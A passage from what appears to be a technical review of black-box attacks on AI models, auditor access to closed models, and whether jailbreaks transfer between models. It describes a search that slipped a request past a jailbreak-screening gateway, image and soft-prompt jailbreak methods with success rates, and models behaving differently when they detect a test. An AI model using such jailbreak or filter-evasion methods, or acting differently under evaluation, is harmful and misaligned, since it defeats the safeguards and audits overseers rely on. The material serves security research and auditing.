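A rate limit helps only against attacks that need very many requests. In 2019, according to the HopSkipJumpAttack paper, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the median attack in Ilyas and colleagues' table would take about 6 minutes if the model returned all probabilities, 28 minutes if it returned only the top score, and 25 hours if it returned only labels. A text-only image attack that uses 1,000 queries would take 33 seconds.

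Prices can also limit attacks. Clarifai, another image-recognition company, charged about $2.40 per 1,000 predictions in 2018. At that rate, the attack that used all the probabilities would have cost about $28 and the label-only attack almost $6,500. But the newer attacks often need fewer than 100 queries on text, and a limit strict enough to stop them would also block many paying customers.

### Account bans

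Bans seem to deter researchers. Chen and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro out of the RL-ATTACK tests because, they wrote, even a handful of prompts that break the rules could get an account suspended, which made systematic testing infeasible for them. This is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the lack of published attacks.

It is less clear how well bans stop attackers, who do not need repeatable measurements and may be willing to use several accounts. Bans also depend on the provider noticing something objectionable, and a question about which of two dog photographs looks less like a dog is harder to spot than a request for a weapon. The search on Jev involved more than a million queries, so any limits TypeSafe had did not prevent it.

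### Detecting near-duplicate queries

Most query attacks send long series of almost identical inputs, which is hard to hide. A provider could store a compact fingerprint of each recent input and flag an account when too many fingerprints lie close together. HopSkipJumpAttack mentioned this possibility in 2019, and Zhang and colleagues propose it as a defence against their own method. The comparison attack might be especially easy to recognise, since every request contains two versions of the same input.

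Neither study measured how many attacks such a detector would catch or how many ordinary customers it would flag. It could flag many customers, because programs often resend a whole conversation with one new message at the end, and frames from a video differ very little.

The attacker may also search outside the system under attack. Hu and colleagues tested Agentgateway, a program that uses Jev to screen requests before they reach a language model. They took texts they had already found by querying Jev directly, tried them on their own copy of the screening step, and sent the best one through the real gateway. The gateway had blocked the original request, which had a jailbreak score of 2.5 against a threshold of 2. The altered version scored below 1.9 and passed in all three trials. The gateway's operator would have seen only a few requests, so only TypeSafe could have noticed the search.

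Surrogate attacks largely avoid this kind of detection, and Nie and colleagues consider them more practical because they need little feedback from the target. An attacker who starts from a surrogate and queries the target only to refine the attack would also give a detector less evidence, though nobody appears to have tested how much less.

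## Two views on the access auditors need

An auditor has a harder job than an attacker. An attacker needs only one input that works, but people who rely on an audit want to know how the model behaves on inputs nobody tried. Unless the developer grants more access, an outside auditor of a closed model has to work with surrogate models and repeated queries, as an attacker does.

Casper and colleagues (2024) and Cen and Alur (2024) disagree about how much more access developers should give auditors. Casper and colleagues argue that an audit limited to inputs and outputs is not rigorous. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur argue that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit and has practical advantages over deeper access. The two positions are compatible in principle, since Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes not enough, and they differ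 mainly over how often it falls short.

### The case against relying on black-box audits

Casper and colleagues first criticize black-box audits for their limited coverage. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter, and the results depend on those guesses. A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

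A second complaint is that outsiders cannot test a model separately from its filters, which matters if someone later bypasses them.

Black-box audits also give limited help in explaining or repairing a fault. Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations tend not to match how they reached them. The main way to repair a fault is to train the model on the examples it failed on, which may leave the cause in place. Casper and colleagues point to experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training of language models.

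Finally, many techniques are impossible from outside. The table condenses their list and gives the lowest level of access that allows each technique.

| Technique | What it requires | Lowest sufficient access |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets, manual attacks, attacks transferred from a surrogate, gradient-free search | Queries | Black-box |
| Attacks guided by the model's output probabilities | Probabilities | Grey-box |
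| Gradient-based attacks, and hybrids that combine them with other methods | Gradients | De facto white-box |
| Latent-space attacks and mechanistic interpretability | Weights and activations | De facto white-box |
| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model | De facto white-box |
| Review of methods, data and source code, and tests that fill gaps in the developer's own | Documents and data | Outside-the-box |
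| Copying the weights | Unrestricted access | White-box |

Black-box access is enough for most of the attacks on commercial models described so far. But Casper and colleagues regard many black-box attacks as roundabout versions of white-box ones, since the attacker either computes gradients on a different model or estimates them from many of the target's answers. Gradient-based methods can also find inputs that a person writing test prompts would be very unlikely to try, such as strings of apparent gibberish that make a language model misbehave.

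Mechanistic interpretability means working out which internal computations produce a model's behaviour. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to users' politics. From outside, the auditor can only compare the chatbot's answers to conservative and liberal users. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a small classifier to guess a user's politics from the model's internal vectors. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. A successful classifier would be weaker evidence that the model is pandering, because a model may represent a user's politics without using that information.

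Auditors can fine-tune a model to test for dormant abilities. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to do so, and a little further training can reveal this. The result indicates what could happen if the weights leaked or if customers were allowed to fine-tune the model.

Outside-the-box information helps in another way. Reviewers of widely used training datasets have found hateful and child-abuse-related material that earlier checks had missed.

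De facto white-box access, shown in the last row of the table, allows every test that full white-box access does and rules out only copying the weights. Developers who fear theft therefore have a reason to control how auditors access the model's internals, but not necessarily a reason to deny them access.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

Cen and Alur ask which evidence an auditor can attribute to the system that people will use. They consider four things a company could let auditors inspect: the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture without its weights, and the trained model.

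Inspecting a model's training data, training procedure or architecture can raise useful questions, but it cannot establish how the model will behave, because two models can share any one of these and still behave differently. Around 2017, for example, one version of Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the weighting, but an auditor would have had to test the trained model to establish what the feed would show.

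Black-box access is the weakest form of access to a trained model. Cen and Alur compare it to crash-testing a car, while an auditor with the weights can also inspect every part. They see four advantages in the crash test:

- **Fewer secrets are exposed.** The auditor sees only outputs, which reduces the risk to trade secrets, private data and security.
- **Tests can look ahead.** The auditor can try the system before release, in situations that have not yet occurred.
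- **The same audit works on any architecture.** A developer can redesign the model without the auditor having to redesign the tests, and auditors need less technical skill.
- **AI systems are easy to question.** To audit human hiring in the same way, an auditor would have to gather everyone involved and watch them assess invented applications, and they might behave better than usual. A model will assess thousands of applications on request.

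The third advantage matters because an audit that depends on one model's internals may be out of date by the next release, and its results are hard to compare with those for a competitor's model.

Cen and Alur overstate the fourth when they write that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. A company could give auditors a different version from the one it sells, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised the second concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

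They also acknowledge that auditors cannot learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from black-box tests, though these often matter in law. They propose adding specific information, such as log-probabilities, where an audit needs it. They doubt that auditors often need the entire training pipeline, since a procedure meant for many systems cannot be tailored to each one.

### Rates and worst cases

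Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of fault each paper has in mind. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test. A requirement is a function g of the system f, and the system complies if g(f) ≤ 0. One of their examples is a limit η on the gap between the rates at which a hiring tool selects two groups:

g(f) = |selection rate of group 1 − selection rate of group 2| − η

Another is a limit on the worst result over a set S of inputs, where ℓ measures the harm:

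g(f) = max over x in S of ℓ(f(x), x) − η

The first requirement suits black-box testing. Suppose the law allows a gap of 1 percentage point, and the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 equally qualified women. The measured gap is 6 points, with a standard error of about 2. The auditor therefore has good evidence of a violation after 2,000 queries, and seeing the weights would add little.

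The second requirement is much harder to test from outside. A system fails it if even one input in a billion causes a disaster, but 2,000 random queries have only a 0.0002% chance of including such an input. A clever search improves the odds, and gradients are one of the best ways to guide it.

Cen and Alur's main case is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns selection rates, and they see no clear need for more than black-box access to measure them. Casper and colleagues worry about jailbreaks, backdoors and dormant abilities, where a single rare input can matter. Each paper seems right about its own case. Developers and governments worry most about rare, severe failures in closed foundation models, which favours Casper and colleagues' view.

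The statistical framing also helps explain why companies volunteer so little. If auditors presume that a system complies until they prove otherwise, the company gains nothing by providing evidence. If they presume non-compliance, the company has to show that its system complies and may offer deeper access to do so. Local Law 144 requires "statistically significant" audits but doesn't specify which presumption to use. This is a serious gap because a test that presumes compliance can never yield statistically significant proof of it.

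### How a latent-space audit works

Without inside access, auditors cannot run a latent-space audit, for example. In this kind of audit, the auditor changes the model's internal vectors directly and checks whether the output goes wrong, instead of looking for a harmful input.

Let h(x) be the activations at some layer for an input x, and let D be all the layers after it, so that the model's output is D(h(x)). Let L measure how bad the output is, for instance the probability that the model starts to answer a request it should refuse. The auditor then tries to

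maximise L(D(h(x) + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This is the same problem as in projected gradient descent, except that the change δ is added to the activations instead of the pixels. The auditor records a layer's activations for an ordinary input, adds a small random δ, and improves δ with the same kind of gradient steps, but runs only the later layers forward and backward each time. If δ becomes longer than ε, the auditor shrinks it to length ε. Once L stops rising, they move on to other inputs and layers.

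A latent-space attack needs only ∇ᵥL, the gradient at the latent vector. Each step therefore takes less computation than in an input-space attack, which must also backpropagate through the encoder's Jacobian J to reach the pixels. The method also suits language models, because activations can be changed by tiny amounts, which is impossible with whole tokens.

Surviving such an audit is stronger evidence of safety than surviving an input-space attack. Suppose another input x′ has activations within ε of h(x). Then h(x′) − h(x) is one of the changes δ that the bound allows, so

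L(D(h(x′))) ≤ the maximum of L(D(h(x) + δ)) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If even the worst allowed δ does no harm, then x′ does no harm either. The auditor can establish this without having to think of x′, which could be a paraphrase, a translation or a string of gibberish.

In the prototype classifier with class A at (2, 2) and class B at (7, 2), an input at (4, 2) is 0.5 away from the boundary. If ε is 0.4, no change δ can alter the answer. The classifier therefore assigns class A to every picture that the encoder places within 0.4 of (4, 2), whatever its pixels look like.

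In a real network, the auditor can't read off the distance to the boundary and has to search with gradient ascent. The search may miss the worst δ, so surviving it is evidence of robustness but not proof. An input, such as an effective backdoor trigger, might also move the activations by more than ε. Still, Casper and colleagues cite several studies of vision models in which robustness to latent-space attacks was a good sign of robustness to input-space attacks. They expect the method to help particularly with backdoors and deception, because a model's internal vectors represent concepts more abstractly than its inputs do.

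### Failures that no input can cause

A latent-space audit can also find failures that could never happen. For example, an encoder might turn a single number x into the vector (x, x) and feed it to layers that malfunction whenever the two coordinates differ by more than 1. An auditor who adds (0.6, −0.6) to (4, 4) gets (4.6, 3.4), which causes a malfunction. But the encoder always produces equal coordinates, so no input can cause this malfunction.

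Real encoders are less rigid but share this property to some degree. There are finitely many prompts of a given length, while δ can take infinitely many values, so most points the auditor can reach do not correspond exactly to any prompt. Some may still be close enough to a real prompt's activations to reveal a real fault.

The choice of layer and bound (ε) matters. A language model's last-layer activations are its logits, and anyone who can raise one logit far enough can make any model produce any token. Every model therefore fails at that layer when ε is large enough, so failure there is not evidence about a model's safety. An auditor can set a limit on pixel changes based on what people would notice, but there is no such guide for activations. One reasonable approach would be to base ε on how far the activations move between paraphrases of the same request.

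After finding a failure, the auditor can look for an input that reproduces it:

minimise ‖h(x′) − (h(x) + δ)‖ over real inputs x′

If the search finds an x′ that comes close and the model fails on it too, the fault is real. If it finds no such input, the fault may still be real, because the search may have been too weak. So a latent-space failure is better treated as a lead to investigate than as a confirmed fault, though a developer may still want to train the model against it.

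### Compromise forms of access

The smallest concession a developer can make is to improve black-box access by letting auditors switch off the filters and query a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Switching off the filters answers one of Casper and colleagues' complaints, and neither change requires giving auditors access to gradients.

A grey-box interface gives auditors more access, including to log-probabilities. An auditor who wants to know how often a model would answer "yes" can then read the probability instead of sampling a thousand answers. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the auditor's own data and seeing the filters' responses to individual prompts as grey-box access. Companies have some reason to hesitate to share log-probabilities, which can help outsiders work out a model's size.

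The two papers disagree about whether grey-box access allows latent-space attacks. Casper and colleagues rule them out in their table, whereas Charnock and colleagues list them among the benefits of such access. The answer depends on what the interface lets the auditor do. The search described above requires writing changed values back into the model and obtaining gradients, so being able to read some activations is not enough.

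With de facto white-box access, the auditor sends a program, the company's servers run it on the model, and the auditor gets the results. An OpenAI service that let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 was an early, limited example. However, the results can leak the weights. If an auditor sees that an activation is 2 and that its product with a weight is 6, the weight must be 3. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that developers should be able to object to particular requests, with a process for settling disputes.

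Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model. The company provides a stand-in model and data that contain no secrets, the auditors write and debug their code on these, and the code then runs on the real system. This keeps the auditors away from the weights, but it slows exploration because every surprising result requires another round. The auditors also need a way to confirm that the code ran on the right model.

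Secure facilities are more flexible. Auditors work on the developer's premises with full access and take nothing away. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules can add protection, as they do in financial auditing. Auditors bound by such rules might even pose less risk than a developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

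According to Charnock and colleagues, companies may lack staff with the time or experience to run these safeguards. Cryptographic tools and secure enclaves (sealed hardware in which neither side can see the other's secrets) probably need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models. The researchers also warn against substituting one kind of access for another. A backdoor may remain very hard to find by querying a model, even if the auditor has the model's entire training dataset.

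### What evaluators get in practice

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the field as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. A few government institutes had seen models' reasoning or internal documents, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited. Most assessments examined a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated their systems without letting outsiders assess the new version.

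Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The dates are their January 2026 estimates of when each level would become feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access to the model | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with reasoning and logits visible and filters optional | Already |
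| 2, moderate | Months or more | Grey-box access to the main systems, with all safeguards removable | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of weights, training data and deployment, with tamper-evident records | Possibly late 2027 |

At the first level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second, they rerun some of its internal tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. Only the fourth level is meant to rule out deliberate deception. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the earliest audits at the first level.

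Charnock and colleagues reported similar limits on access in January 2026. They knew of no case in which outside evaluators had tried white-box methods on a closed model. Evaluators also had little time, and those testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. METR received a statement that its findings on one OpenAI model did not contradict the company's internal results, which is much less informative than seeing those results. Access was most generous for safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government institutes several versions of their filters, with details of how they worked.

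Casper co-wrote both January papers, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for evaluators, so their call for more access is unsurprising. Their account of current practice relies on public information and may omit confidential arrangements.

### Evaluator access under the EU code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means for each model. Companies can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as three levels:

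- **Best practice** means black-box access before release, including versions without safety training, the model's reasoning, and the option to turn filters off.
- **The state of the art** adds log-probabilities, control over how the model picks its tokens, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, and the filters' responses.
- **More innovative methods** include activations, gradients and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses.

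The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Charnock and colleagues read the code as not generally obliging a company to give auditors access to the latent space, but they consider the middle level of access clearly feasible for the leading companies. They stress that the code is open to interpretation and that their reading is not official.

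### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

In the United States, six companies promised to hire outside auditors in an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the government announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

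On 3 December, the administration's AI task force set deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company is to appoint an outside auditor and set up its own team to check the safety of its models by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for internal controls in place and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

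The reported commitments do not specify how much access auditors get. A company could apparently keep its promise either by hiring a firm that only queries the model or by giving an auditor gradients and training records. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors. Cen and Alur call such auditors "external" and use "third-party" for auditors whom the audited company does not hire. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients.

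Two of the six companies had already announced more specific plans. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. A week later, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) questioned whether this approach would create meaningful oversight.

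Employee-like access could mean several things in Casper and colleagues' terms. An employee who reads internal reports and talks to researchers has outside-the-box access, while one who runs experiments on activations has something close to white-box access. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems, which could require both kinds of access.

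In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and the interpretability company Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of Altman's pledge.

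## When an attack built on one model works on another

When Oldewage and colleagues tried their poisoned support sets on a second encoder, the attack lost most of its effect. O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues built on three open encoders, succeeded on 77% of images across ten frontier models. These results point in opposite directions on whether hiding a model's latent space protects it from attacks built on a surrogate. Several groups' findings on what makes an attack transfer also seem to conflict at first.

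### Two networks that compute the same function

The clearest result is a proof in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, which Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues published in October 2025. Their network turns an input x into a latent vector φ(x), then computes a score as a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates, with weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

They compare it with a second network that has the same latent space transformed by an invertible matrix Q, which might rotate it. The second network's weights compensate for the change:

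φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw

When the second network computes its score, Q and Q⁻¹ cancel:

w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x)

The two networks therefore give the same score for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by querying them. Perturbing an input only produces another input, so it changes both networks' scores by the same amount.

A latent-space perturbation δ changes the first network's score by w · δ and the second's by w̃ · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The two changes are equal only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ, which an arbitrary Q will not usually satisfy.

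Suppose the latent space has two coordinates, the first network's score is the first coordinate, and Q swaps the coordinates. The second network's score is then the second coordinate.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | (3, 2), score 3 | (2, 3), score 3 |
| Altered input | (1, 2), score 1 | (2, 1), score 1 |
| (−2, 0) added to the latent vector | (1, 2), score 1 | (0, 3), score 3 |

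The altered input lowers both scores by 2. Adding (−2, 0) directly works only on the first network, because the second stores the relevant information in its other coordinate. An attacker who knew Q could instead add Q⁻¹δ, which here is (0, −2), to lower the second network's score by 2.

### How much survives a random rotation

Gupta and colleagues then calculated how much of a latent-space attack survives when Q is a random rotation or reflection. If δ may have length ε at most, the strongest attack on the first network points along w:

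δ = ε · w/‖w‖

This changes the first network's score by ε‖w‖. Dividing the second network's change by the first's gives the transfer ratio:

R = w · (Qw)/‖w‖² = cos θ

Here θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation turns w towards a random direction, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. If the latent space has H dimensions, the squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and each averages 1/H. The typical size of R is therefore 1/√H. When H is large, R nearly follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation, and the average size of a normal variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, of its standard deviation:

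average |R| ≈ √(2/(πH))

Language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters often have a width of H = 4,096. At that width, 1/√H is 1/64, or 1.6%, and the average size of R is about 1.2%. An attack that shifts the first network's score by 10 would shift the second's by about 0.12 on average, and half the time the shift would be in the wrong direction.

A large effect is extremely unlikely. The chance that at least a share t of the effect carries over, in either direction, obeys

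P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

For t = 10% and H = 4,096, this is less than three in a billion. Only the chance of a large effect falls exponentially with width, although the paper says the size of the harm does. The average size is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it.

Real models trained separately don't compute the same function, and their latent spaces differ by more than a rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. An outsider also cannot add anything to the internal vectors of a commercial model, so they cannot attempt the latent-space attacks covered by half of the proof. That half of the proof matters for closed models mainly if some attacks made through ordinary inputs behave like latent-space attacks, as Gupta and colleagues argue image jailbreaks do.

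### Ten classifiers and eight language models

To test the idea on real networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, and all had about 95% accuracy. The researchers took 20 images of one class and looked for a single perturbation that would make a classifier assign all of them to another chosen class. They added this perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers.

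Pixel perturbations worked about as well on other classifiers as on the ones they were built on, or slightly worse. Activation perturbations worked on the classifiers they were built on but hardly at all on others, except at the first layer. Some of those transferred, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much at that point. Larger activation perturbations strengthened the attack on the original classifier but didn't help it transfer. Using up to seven classifiers as surrogates didn't help either.

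For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A language model normally looks up a fixed vector for each token it reads. A soft prompt instead supplies vectors directly, and these can take any values, so an attacker can tune them by gradient descent. They put 80 such vectors in front of harmful requests and tuned them until the model was likely to comply.

The experiment covered eight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, split into three groups. Models in the same group had equal widths, so that soft prompt vectors built on one would fit the others. Soft prompts that worked on one model almost never made another in its group more harmful. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because results on the attacked model itself varied a lot between the five runs. If a soft prompt barely works on the model it was built for, its failure on another model reveals little about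 transfer.

Attacks made of ordinary text did better. The researchers took 16 open models that accept both images and text, tuned a string of tokens against two of them at a time, and tried it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher on models that shared an underlying language model with those used for tuning. The vision encoder made little difference, but the prompts contained no images, so this was in effect another test of language models. Text attacks can therefore transfer, but the range is so wide that the label "input-space" is little help in predicting whether an attack will transfer between a particular pair of models.

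### When latent spaces line up

The proof does not rule out latent-space attacks transferring between models whose coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues created such models by fine-tuning a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three different datasets and saving a copy every 200 steps, which gave 13 models including the original. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these models, and many worked as well on the other versions as on the one they were built on.

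The researchers compared the models' internal vectors for the same 100 texts. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Nie and colleagues used to choose layers for O-Attack, was above 0.99 for the related models but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for the unrelated ones.

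The high CKA scores among unrelated models are consistent with the proof. Rotations don't affect CKA, so two models can score 0.99 while using entirely different coordinates. Cosine similarity compares the coordinates themselves, which determine whether a latent-space perturbation transfers between models.

This result matters for companies that fine-tune an open model and keep their version private. A few hundred steps of training change the latent space very little, so anyone with the original has a very good surrogate.

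### Image jailbreaks that did not transfer

Gupta and colleagues' work grew out of a puzzling result in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024). Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues had expected image jailbreaks to transfer, since misleading images transfer between classifiers and text jailbreaks transfer between language models. They used more than 40 open models that accept images, including 18 they built themselves.

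In one study, researchers optimised an image so that a model would give harmful answers to many different requests. This always worked on the attacked model, usually in fewer than 500 gradient steps. But images optimised on any one of 30 models had no effect on the others, even when two models shared a vision encoder or a language model. Images optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no other models.

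Optimising an image to jailbreak eight models took no more steps than optimising one to jailbreak a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that this is because there are so many possible images. A string of 20 tokens has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ possible values, while a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has about 10 to the power of 1.9 million. With that many options, an optimiser could find an image that exploits a different weakness in each model rather than one they share.

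Freedom can't be the whole explanation, because O-Attack has a lot of it too, and its images transferred well. With a limit of 16 brightness levels either way, each number in the image can take 33 values, which allows more than 10 to the power of 200,000 versions of a 224 by 224 picture.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for easier cases. They started several models from the same vision encoder, the same language model and the same connector, the small network between the two. The models differed only in their later training:

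- **Extra training data.** The image partly transferred. A language model acting as judge rated the target models' answers at 40% to 60% on a scale of harmful helpfulness, up from about 15%. The attacked model reached about 87.5%.
- **More training on the same data.** The effect faded as training went on. After three passes through the data instead of one, the target scored about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
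- **A separate first stage for the connector.** The image did not transfer at all.

With eight such close relatives as surrogates, the attack scored near the maximum on most targets, but it still failed on the model whose connector had a separate first stage.

That last failure is the most informative. This kind of training adjusts only the connector and the language model, so both models had the same vision encoder, and the altered image produced the same encoder vectors in each. The jailbreak must therefore have failed later, in the connector or the language model.

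Gupta and colleagues argue more broadly that text is the real input of such a model, and that an image acts more like a perturbation of the language model's internal vectors. Strictly, an altered image is an input-space perturbation, and by their own proof it would transfer perfectly between models that compute the same function. But their argument makes sense for the language model, which receives whatever vectors the connector produces, and each connector may map an unusual encoder vector differently.

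They tested this by perturbing the vectors that come out of the connector, using gradients from the language model alone. These attacks did transfer, which suggests that the connector was the obstacle. The paper's abstract attributes the success to well-aligned latent spaces just after the connector, but in the paper's measurements, no two models had similar image vectors at that point. The vectors became similar only at the last layer of the language model, and only when two models shared the same language model. The fine-tuned Llama models are much better evidence that alignment restores transfer.

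### Later attempts at image jailbreaks

Others have since made some progress in transferring image jailbreaks, which Schaeffer and colleagues had not ruled out. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreak images sit in very narrow regions of low loss. The loss was almost zero on the attacked model, but changing that model's weights by only about 0.0002 broke the attack, and switching to a different model is a much larger change.

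The researchers traced this fragility to the model's early layers and to fine pixel patterns with little meaning. Their method, FORCE, searches for wider regions where the attack works and weakens those patterns. They built up to 100 images on LLaVA-v1.5, an open model, and counted the attack as successful if any image made the target model comply. The table gives the range over three sets of harmful requests.

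| Target model | Ordinary gradient attack | FORCE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0–1% | 1–3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1–3% | 1–5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4–16% | 6–19% |

The improvement is large in relative terms, but the attack still failed on nearly every request to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Its success rate was much higher, from 28% to 92%, on three open models that, like LLaVA, connect a separate vision encoder to a language model.

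*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes the search more thoroughly. Its method, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and rescales the image during optimisation and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rewards any answer close in meaning to the intended one, rather than requiring an exact sequence of words as the usual objective does.

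UltraBreak, using a single surrogate with 7 billion parameters, succeeded on 39% of requests to GPT-4.1 nano, 42% to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% to Claude 3 Haiku. Without any attack, the same models complied with 26%, 28% and 6% of the requests, so the attack added about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers had left out the most harmful requests, and all three models were small and far from the frontier even then.

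Cui and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The table shows the results on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The last column averages three open target models and omits a fourth, LLaVA-v1.6, which complied with 91% of requests even without an image.

| Version of the attack | Surrogate | Three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Text prompt alone | 10% | 4% |
| Image without the constraints | 63% | 13% |
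| Image that aims for exact words | 58% | 24% |
| Full method | 73% | 46% |

Without the constraints, the attack did 10 points worse on the surrogate and 33 points worse on the other models. Going back to exact words made it 15 points worse on the surrogate and 22 points worse on the others. How an attacker searches can therefore greatly affect transfer, even with the same surrogate, target models and requests.

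### Three differences between the studies

The failed attacks differ from O-Attack in where the attacker makes the change, what they optimise, and what counts as success, so these results do not necessarily conflict.

| Attack | Where the change is made | What the attacker optimises | What counts as success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft prompts (Gupta and colleagues) | Latent vectors | The surrogate's written answer | A harmful answer | Almost none between unrelated models |
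| Text strings (Gupta and colleagues) | Text | The surrogate's written answer | A harmful answer | 0–100% |
| Image jailbreaks (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Pixels | The surrogate's written answer | Harmful answers to many requests | None, except between close relatives |
| UltraBreak (Cui and colleagues) | Pixels | The meaning of the surrogate's answer | Harmful answers to many requests | About 12 points above the baseline on commercial models |
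| O-Attack (Nie and colleagues) | Pixels | The surrogate encoders' latent vectors | A description that matches another picture | 77% |

O-Attack is a pixel-space attack, although its objective uses latent vectors. The attacker reads those vectors only on surrogates and gives the target only an altered picture, so the proof about latent-space perturbations doesn't apply. Whether the pixel changes work on the target depends on whether it responds to the picture in a similar way to the surrogate, even if their latent coordinates differ.

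The location of the perturbation is the best-tested factor. In the ResNet18 experiment, moving the perturbation from the pixels to the activations removed most of the transfer, while the networks, the objective and the definition of success stayed the same.

Cui and colleagues partly tested how an attack's objective affects transfer. They showed that attacks aimed at meaning transfer better than attacks aimed at exact words, but both kinds start from the surrogate's written answer. They did not compare either kind with attacks that match an encoder's latent vectors.

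A jailbreak also has to overcome refusal training, which is a convincing reason to expect it to transfer less well than a misdescription. But none of these experiments changed only the outcome, so the claim that the outcome matters is still an inference. Gupta and colleagues list further differences between the image attacks that failed and those that worked. Some successful attacks put recognisable content into the image, some only made the model's language more toxic, and some aimed at one request instead of many. The researchers say it remains unclear which difference is decisive.

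One explanation would fit most of the results. O-Attack moves a picture's latent vector towards that of an ordinary photograph, and every connector has learned to translate such vectors. Nothing keeps a jailbreak image's vector near those of ordinary photographs, so it can land in a region that no photograph reaches, where each connector's output depends on chance details of its training. Models with the same encoder but different connectors would then describe photographs alike but respond differently to the same jailbreak image, as Schaeffer and colleagues found. This explanation is still a guess, because none of these studies measured how far jailbreak images lie from ordinary ones.

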